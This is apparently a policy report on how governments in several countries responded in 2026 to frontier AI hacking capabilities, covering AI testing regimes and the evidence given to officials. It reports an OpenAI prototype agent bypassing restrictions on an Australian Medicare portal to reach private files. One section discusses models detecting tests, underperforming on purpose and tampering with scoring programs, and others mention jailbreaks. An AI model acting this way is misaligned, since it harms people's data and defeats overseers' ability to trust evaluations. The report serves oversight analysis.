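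Zhang and colleagues describe the Chinese rules as aimed mainly at harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks. A model with Mythos's hacking ability could in principle still give acceptable political answers. In a paper presented in June 2026, they recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks.

China was nevertheless moving in that direction before Mythos. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025 a technical committee updated its guidance to include the risk of people losing control of AI. Two months later a government-affiliated institute published tests of fifteen Chinese coding models and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a complete attack program from a model. A similar concern alarmed American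 officials in April 2026.

### Mythos in London and Brussels

Britain responded to Mythos by testing it. UK AISI had been examining frontier models since 2023, so it needed no new law, money or agreement in principle to do so. Responding to a striking release is largely routine for a government with a working test office, as the plans view predicts.

Kingdon's theory does less well at explaining why Britain did not introduce binding rules. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised such rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration. In April 2026 they had a proposal waiting, an expert office and a new cause for alarm, which in Kingdon's theory is a good moment to act. Yet in October the institute still said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. Britain was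 plausibly cautious because it depended on American companies and goodwill. The White House could ask developers to withhold new models from British testers, and reportedly did.

The European Union asked for access to Mythos but could not require it in April, even though it was the only one of the three governments with a binding law on evaluation. The AI Act mainly obliges developers to run the evaluations, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties began only on 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic's announcement. Lawyers could also dispute whether Anthropic had put Mythos on the European market, because the company had kept it off general sale.

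The Commission can now demand a model's source code and weights and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). Legislators settled those powers in 2024, so Mythos did not cause them, though it may have given officials a reason to use them sooner.

Mythos led governments in Britain and the EU to use the arrangements they already had. In Washington, it led to a new order from an administration that had spent a year dismissing the subject and had more catching up to do.

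### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia is the hardest case for all three explanations. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) reports that the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024 and three ways to make them law. One of the ten concerned testing. The government did not adopt the guardrails.

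Campaigners tried to use OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to restart the debate. In a press release, *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (EIN Presswire, 2025), they cited the company's own warnings about biological weapons. They also complained that Australia had no safety institute, unlike every other signatory of the Seoul Declaration, an international agreement on AI safety.

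On 25 November 2025, Australian ministers announced an AI safety institute that would monitor and test new AI systems, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). GPT-5's release may have contributed to the decision, but Australia had signed an international declaration on AI safety more than a year before the model was released.

The government then dropped the guardrails. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and gave the institute A$30 million but no legal powers. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, said officials were building expertise on advanced AI to decide "when and how to respond". Four months after the plan, Anthropic announced Mythos, which seems to be the kind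 of event that passage was meant to cover.

The government changed course in July 2026, but not towards testing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that it would legislate national AI standards, to be introduced in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* describes a speech largely about data centres' energy and water use, and about paying the artists and writers whose work trains AI.

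On 20 July the government added a list of safety priorities. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) says they covered a duty of care for online services, privacy, workplace safety, consumer protection and automated decisions by federal agencies. The list did not include independent tests of frontier models. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the July plan as a reversal of the voluntary approach. Ministers were therefore clearly willing to regulate, but three months after Mythos they still did not seem to regard testing as urgent.

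By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, though ministers did not know it. In June, a prototype model that OpenAI was still training bypassed restrictions on a health statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached private files. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

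The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, dates the message to 10 September. It also reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities and that officials now hoped to introduce the bill by the end of the year.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory duties for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, manage serious risks, and publish their safety frameworks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused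 to be assessed. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

Much of this is still an intention. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the government had published no draft bill, no start date and no threshold for deciding which models count. It is therefore unclear whether the evaluation would have to happen before release. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

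A release cannot explain the proposal, because the model that prompted it was still in training, and Mythos had not led to a similar proposal in seven months. Older plans explain part of it. The institute was ready to do the testing, and *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the regulator would be included in bills that officials were already writing. But those plans had not included independent evaluation, and the government had dropped the earlier proposal that did.

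Australia's interests also do not establish whether it would have acted without the release. The government was courting investment from AI companies, and OpenAI was helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, which should have made ministers more lenient towards the industry. Many voters distrusted the industry, but that had not led ministers to propose testing in July.

The breach is a better explanation. Albanese conceded that its direct implications were "minor", but it happened to the government's own website, the company responsible handled it badly, and nobody could dismiss it as marketing. Thomas Birkland's idea of a focusing event fits the breach much better than it fits Mythos. Any explanation of testing rules based only on releases will miss cases like this one.

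### A simulated attack and its 82%

If a minor breach could move Australia this far, a serious attack might persuade governments to require licences. Le and colleagues simulated this using a licensing bill for frontier models, apparently modelled on SB 1047, that a governor had vetoed. The bill's predicted chance of passing rose to 0.82 one week after a catastrophic AI attack.

Language models played the politicians, voters, companies and agencies. The researchers gave each agent a set of incentives, such as re-election or profit, in which AI safety counted for little. Each agent then rated the bill from –2 to +2 and also rated how much it cared about AI in the circumstances. Another agent, playing the government, weighted these ratings by each group's electoral power and produced a probability.

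The same system was also run in other imagined circumstances, this time for a frontier training licence in 2028 and a milder duty to report large training runs:

| Circumstances | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After an AI attack on a power grid | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A shrinking economy that relies on AI for growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
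| Before an election | 0.18 | 0.62 |

These results seem to support the idea that a shock makes strict rules possible, but they are weak evidence. The simulation comes from an early system that Le and colleagues have since replaced, and they describe its figures as "not empirical predictions".

The main problem is circularity. The researchers told the agents what each group wanted and that a catastrophe had happened. When the researchers reversed the decisive condition in five real cases, the prediction changed direction every time. They took this as a sign that the model was reasoning from incentives instead of recalling what had happened, but the result is equally consistent with the model following its instructions. The model was also trained on a great deal of writing about how disasters lead to new laws, so it may be repeating the theory we want to test.

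The model's estimates are also less precise than they look. It gave 0.82 to both the licence and the much milder reporting duty after the attack, and elsewhere to a ban on AI voices in automated calls and an executive directive on AI. The figure seems to mean "very likely". The starting estimates also vary. The model gave 0.35 to a neutral description of a bill like SB 1047, but it gave the 2028 licence 0.08 in one exercise and 0.04 in another.

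The agents also don't behave much like politicians. In a related simulation of American controls on chip exports, ten agents made 270 attempts to persuade one another over ten rounds, and none changed its position. In May 2026, a signing ceremony was cancelled within hours of a few telephone calls. People changing their minds mattered most in that episode, and the simulation doesn't capture it.

The early system correctly classified 37 of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, but a language model may have learned the outcomes of famous bills during training. When Le and colleagues asked models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, the strongest answered all six correctly. A test that rules this out needs bills that failed after a model's training ended, and they could find only three. They have therefore stored 68 predictions about pending bills, which they can check once the current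 Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Their newer benchmark gives a slightly better hint. They scored its forecasts by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on adopted measures and on failed ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. A model given only the bill scored 0.80, below the 0.86 achieved using only the jurisdiction. When the model was also given the events that preceded the bill, it scored 0.89. Earlier events seem to help predict whether a measure passes, but the jurisdiction alone predicts this nearly as well.

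### The United States without Mythos

Whether the United States would have acted without Mythos depends on whether we assume other models with similar abilities would still have existed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly matched Mythos by early May. Without Mythos, officials would probably have encountered the same hacking ability within weeks, from a company they liked better. They might have heard about it later and worried less, because OpenAI restricted its model less tightly. But this would more likely have delayed government action by months than by years.

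If instead no company had reached that level in 2026, CAISI could still have signed its three agreements in May, because everything it needed for them was in place before Mythos. California and New York would still have had their disclosure laws.

The June order seems much less likely in that scenario. Its central provision is a classified test of hacking ability, and few officials would have fought over who should run such a test if no model's hacking ability had worried them. Later incidents could not easily have replaced Mythos as the reason for the order either, because agents that break into websites depend on much the same skills.

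## How good the evidence shown to officials was

The tests in the June order cover only hacking ability, so the case for the order depends largely on how well anyone had measured that ability when officials were deciding. Officials can learn that a model is dangerous from its developer's claims, a government's own tests, or harm the model has already done. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic had made many claims about Mythos, UK AISI had published a test of it, and apparently nobody had reported criminals using it in an attack. Officials may also have seen classified assessments, which outsiders cannot judge.

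### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published its technical evidence on the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company's researchers used the model to look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, then gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Mythos first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, reading the code and running the program to test their guesses. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

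The oldest flaw found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data, each one acknowledges the ranges of data it has received, and OpenBSD did not check where an acknowledged range began. An attacker could give a starting point so far away that the system's arithmetic overflowed, which made the number seem both too low and too high. OpenBSD then tried to write to an invalid place in memory and crashed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

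After finding a flaw, an attacker must still exploit it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another internal test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos completely hijacked ten programs and Opus 4.6 hijacked none.

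Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to produce an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. This should perhaps worry officials most, because these engineers could not have mounted such an attack alone. But it is an anecdote about the company's own staff, which is much weaker evidence than an uplift study.

### What outsiders could check

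Anthropic named three of the flaws it had found: the OpenBSD flaw, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Anthropic said the software's maintainers had fixed all three by the time of the announcement, and anyone could examine the fixes. The flaws were real but not equally dangerous. The Linux chain let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine, but Carlini and colleagues conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

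The rest was much harder to verify. Maintainers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish details that attackers could still use. It hired security contractors to check the reports before it sent them out. In the 198 reports they had reviewed, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and came within one level of it 98% of the time. Anthropic extrapolated from these results that it had probably found thousands of other serious flaws. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, and the company sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so those 198 may not be typical of the others.

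For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a "hash", a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company had in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August, eleven weeks after Trump signed the order. Officials who had to decide in May therefore had no assurance that they could check the documents in time.

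*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects reports from outside organisations that had used Mythos. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

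The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, were less impressed. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was notably better than the AI tools they already used. But curl was an unusually hard test, because several of those tools had already checked the code.

Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase supports Anthropic's case less than it appears to, because the company was offering up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This claim is also inconclusive, because recognising a flaw is probably easier once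 somebody has found it.

The evidence on exploits is much better. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and concluded that Mythos was a major advance. Developers supplied some of the scores, and a benchmark built by Anthropic contributed a good deal to the result. But UK AISI's tests and two benchmarks based on real flaws in widely used software also contributed a good deal.

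*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read the documents published with a new model as advertising for customers and investors. An official who followed this advice would have rightly doubted how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, but underestimated its ability to exploit them.

### What UK AISI tested

Officials could check some of Anthropic's claims against UK AISI's own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

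A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking round the network to taking it over entirely, which UK AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment.

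The table combines the April results with those UK AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

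Mythos was the first model to take over the whole company network. In the April report, it completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of "Cooling Tower", so this did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

With only ten attempts, two equally good versions of Mythos could have succeeded six times and three times by luck. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved. Ten attempts are also too few to establish that GPT-5.5, which succeeded three times, was exactly as good as the earlier Mythos.

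The two versions of the model confused the public debate. According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April. If so, the British results that officials could read in April understated the hacking ability of the model that dozens of companies were already using. Pre-release tests can understate a model's abilities whenever the developer keeps improving it after giving testers a copy.

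The ranges were also easier targets than most real networks. They had no defenders watching for intruders or trying to remove them, and they lacked much of the defensive software that companies often have. Actions that would have set off an alarm did not count against the model. The model started with access to the network, which real attackers must first obtain.

UK AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. This was narrower than some of the talk in Washington, but it fits Vance's reported worry about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants quite well, since many of those are small and some are weakly defended.

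The test may have understated Mythos's abilities in one respect. The model was still making progress when it reached its token limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Whether Mythos broke the trend

UK AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. UK AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

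UK AISI's tests could not show how large the jump was. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even though the testers limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, thought people were overreacting. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May, he criticised a popular graph by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete. METR's estimate for Mythos was about 16 hours. Marcus objected that the graph covered only software and that it required a model to succeed only half the time, which is no use to anyone who needs reliable work. He also noted that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the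 Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticized METR for using contrived tasks and for comparing the models with a very small and biased sample of people. Even the broad index was disputed, as a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter shows. Outsiders put Mythos on trend, but Anthropic's own version of the index seemed to show six months of progress in 2.2 months. One participant replied that both claims used the same underlying data.

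Marcus was probably right about general ability and software. When UK AISI recalculated the trend from METR's figures, adding Mythos shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4, which is hardly a break from the trend. But his article was not about hacking, where the evidence suggests there was a break. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking benchmarks since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

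A seven-month lead means models would otherwise have reached Mythos's level in about November 2026. Officials who thought Mythos was a leap and sceptics who thought it was a small step therefore disagreed about less than a year of progress.

A model can be dangerous without breaking a trend, because steady progress can still give it a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked. Opus 4.6 completed half of the 32 steps on average and never took over the network, while the early Mythos completed six more on average and took it over in three of ten attempts. That is a moderate improvement in average steps, but a large change for the network's owner, who now faces an intruder that sometimes succeeds.

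This also weakens Marcus's point about reliability. A criminal who can easily try again may need to succeed only once, whereas an employer can't use a programmer who fails half the time. But a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders, and UK AISI's ranges had no defenders.

If Mythos was close to the trend in AI models' hacking ability, officials had less reason to be surprised by it, because UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 had already shown that ability rising fast.

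### Evidence of harm

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence against the claims about hacking ability, because OpenAI had restricted who could use its most advanced hacking model, companies were repairing their software, and victims of a break-in may not notice it for a long time.

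Anthropic's emphasis on zero-days may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, also from Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) wrote that a large fraction of real harm comes from "N-days", which are publicly known flaws that many owners have not yet fixed on their machines. The published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. If N-days cause much of the damage, Mythos's skill at turning known flaws into exploits is a better indication of the harm it could do than the number of unknown flaws it found. The evidence for a large advance was also stronger for that skill than for finding unknown flaws.

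In spring, officials had to decide based only on what the models were able to do. Governments got evidence from real networks when break-ins by AI agents came to light from July onwards, after Trump had signed his order. Waiting would have given officials firmer evidence, but only after people had been harmed.

### Two ways a test can mislead

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Tests often contain clues, such as an unusually tidy network, an invented company or hidden text placed there only to be found. A model that notices them might refuse requests it would otherwise accept, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities if its training has rewarded it for seeming harmless.

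Testers can make their tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test, or train it further on the task to bring out abilities it has not shown. None of these methods is certain to work. A high score on a hacking test is therefore more informative than a low one, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one.

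A model can sometimes cheat, however. It might find the flag in a file that the testers forgot to remove, look up the solution online, or tamper with the scoring program. It might also remember the answer from its training data. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing Mythos on zero-days, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.

Unclear instructions can make a test score misleading. In CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic cited in its announcement, a model receives a description of an old flaw in a program and must make the program crash. Epoch AI found that the instructions do not make it very clear that the model must use only that flaw. Models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if they may use any flaw, so a model may lose marks for crashing a program in the wrong way. Testers need to read what a model did as well as count its successes.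 In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the scoring program has failed the exercise but has still shown some hacking ability.

Neither of UK AISI's posts on Mythos covers whether the model detected that it was being tested or whether it cheated. The comparison between models is probably fairly reliable because all of them attacked the same ranges, but a newer model may be better at detecting tests and at cheating.

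The American order makes such errors harder for outsiders to catch, because the benchmark is secret and the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can correct a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evidence first and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure buildings and expert staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. But the extra step would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

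### Whether demonstrations change minds

The quality of evidence does not reliably determine whether it persuades people. Campaigners and officials often assume that people will take AI more seriously once they have seen what it can do. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security held a closed-door session in which members of Congress and their staff saw demonstrations of "jailbroken" models. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes similar demonstrations that the non-profit CivAI gave to state legislators and NIST staff. The accounts of these demonstrations include no measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

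Experiments on the public give little evidence that using AI makes people afraid of it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came away with a more positive view of the technology.

In another experiment, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 American workers paid tasks under either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later they asked the workers what they thought of using AI in government decisions. The experience had made little difference to their opinions, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

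This fits the history of spring 2026 better than it may seem to, because Vance and Bessent do not appear to have used Mythos themselves. By most accounts, a briefing alarmed one and bankers' warnings alarmed the other. But the evidence concerns an AI boss that hands out tasks, which is very different from a model that breaks into networks, and it covers opinions about AI in public services rather than about testing.

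Arguments about danger seem to raise people's estimates of risk, at least briefly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of that risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

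Those figures warrant considerable caution because people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker, Soares, had co-written the book under discussion. Still, newcomers were much easier to persuade than experts, and most senior officials were new to AI hacking in April.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, found larger effects on policy views. The 100 participants read short explanations of the risks, and 56% of those who read one about superintelligence became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This was a pilot study, and Wilson wanted such outreach to work. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, should provide better evidence because it randomly assigns people to different videos and measures their support for regulating AI.

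The closest evidence on officials comes from Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), who surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023 to see how attitudes to AI and its regulation had changed. But everyone in the second survey had lived through ChatGPT's release, months of news coverage and warnings from well-known scientists, so comparing the two years can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the publicity.

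Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment in which officials watched a demonstration of a dangerous AI ability and then reported their views on testing. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. For example, the committee that showed jailbroken models to members of Congress could have asked half of them about testing before the session and the other half afterwards.

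## Whether testing should stay voluntary or become mandatory

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced a frontier model off the market, ten days after President Trump signed an order that kept testing voluntary. American developers therefore already face some compulsion, although no law written for AI models defines when the government may use it. Part of the debate over mandatory testing is whether Congress should write such a law.

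### What each side wants

Trump comes closest to saying that existing law is enough. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, he asked on Truth Social whether anyone had ever seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson's only objection was that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

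The legal case for this position is that the government can already punish people who misuse a model. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer fraud, wire fraud and identity fraud. Ropes & Gray noted that the order expressly mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. The firm warned that the Supreme Court read the computer fraud law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which could complicate such cases.

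Prosecution is a poor substitute for testing because it usually starts after a break-in. It may deter a company from using AI agents carelessly, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Supporters of voluntary testing want companies and officials to agree on a quick and predictable procedure. On 3 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a framework with clear criteria and deadlines that would let companies release models "safely and quickly", according to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies*. He also wanted Congress to set national standards, so OpenAI did not see voluntary review as the final policy. A bill on AI standards from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the voluntary approach into law by having a federal director set up a process for companies to make testing agreements.

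Voluntary testing is faster to arrange. CAISI announced three agreements four weeks after Mythos, while SB 53 took California almost 20 months. Supporters can also argue that voluntary testing makes companies more candid, because a developer that trusts the testers may lend them a model without safeguards and discuss its weaknesses, while one that fears a ban may hand over only what the law requires. Developers have given CAISI models with reduced safeguards under voluntary agreements, but nobody can yet compare this with what American developers would do if testing were mandatory.

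Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, thinks the law must require testing. In September he said the aim was to deploy AI safely "with warning signs flashing red", New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. On 17 November he argued that voluntary testing could not replace national security oversight. According to MeriTalk, he thinks private testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

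Without uniform rules, private testers depend on the companies they assess, which gives the companies power over them and creates possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This dependence is a reason to give testers a legal right of access, but it does not settle whether they should work for the government.

### The framework that nobody outside has read

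The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework the June order called for. It would not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It also would not name the companies that had seen the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

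A few days before the announcement, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three questions that still have no public answers: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

The White House invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to discuss the framework on 4 August. Some of them did not know who was in charge. Industry sources told CNN that the administration had not named a person or office to deal with the companies, and that Sean Cairncross, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick were all helping to lead the work. It was also unclear whether the framework would cover open-weight models.

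Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI in May, and its attendance at the August meeting does not show that it has since agreed to a review. The public may never find out. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that one took place.

In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, said people had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. The White House has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a model could be trained to pass tests the developer had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the confidentiality rules or the list of participants.

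The secrecy also makes it very hard to judge whether voluntary testing works, because the public record would look much as it does now whether every leading developer had submitted every model or one of them had quietly refused.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented model to go through government review since August, though the documentation is little more than a remark by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In the week of the release, he said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". The White House did not answer CBS News' requests for comment.

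The dates leave little room for a full review under the new framework. Companies met officials on 4 August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra 30 days later, on 3 September. Officials could have had their full 30 days only if OpenAI handed over the model by the day of the meeting. The review may have been shorter, since the order sets no minimum. OpenAI may also have started earlier, under its existing agreement with CAISI. Altman spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which fits that agreement at least as well as a review led by the NSA.

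The government probably examined Astra before customers got it. Altman's remark doesn't specify which agency examined it, how long the agency had, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Even a thorough review would be weak evidence about companies that don't want to cooperate, because OpenAI had asked for this kind of procedure.

### The 18 days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Forrest reported in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals.

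The government said it acted because one of the trusted partners, which CNN learnt was Amazon, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic had found only a few fairly minor software flaws, none of which could defeat the safeguards alone, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. If Anthropic was right, the government had punished it for an industry-wide problem. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the government did not disclose the risks it asked the company to address.

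In the last week of June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had promised to look actively for security risks in Fable and deal with them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

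The administration's use of "approve" is striking because it stated in its order that it was not creating a licence. In practice, Fable 5 went through something very like a licensing review, but after its release and without a published procedure.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 at about the same time, when the White House wanted it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Gold describes this as a request, while the article on the Fable controls calls it an order. OpenAI may not have seen much difference, because Anthropic had just lost two models. OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

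Anthropic released Fable 5 eight weeks before the August framework was ready, so the case is not evidence that the framework fails. It is more useful for comparing the burdens of acting before and after release. The suspension lasted 18 days, less than a full 30-day review, but it disrupted service for customers who had already started using the model, and Anthropic could not plan for it. The company might have preferred a 30-day review that it knew about in advance.

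A review before release might also have found the jailbreak, since someone outside Anthropic found one within three days. It is less clear that this would have been a good reason to hold back the model. Basic jailbreaks worked on public models when UK AISI tried them in 2024, so requiring models to have no jailbreaks could block nearly every release.

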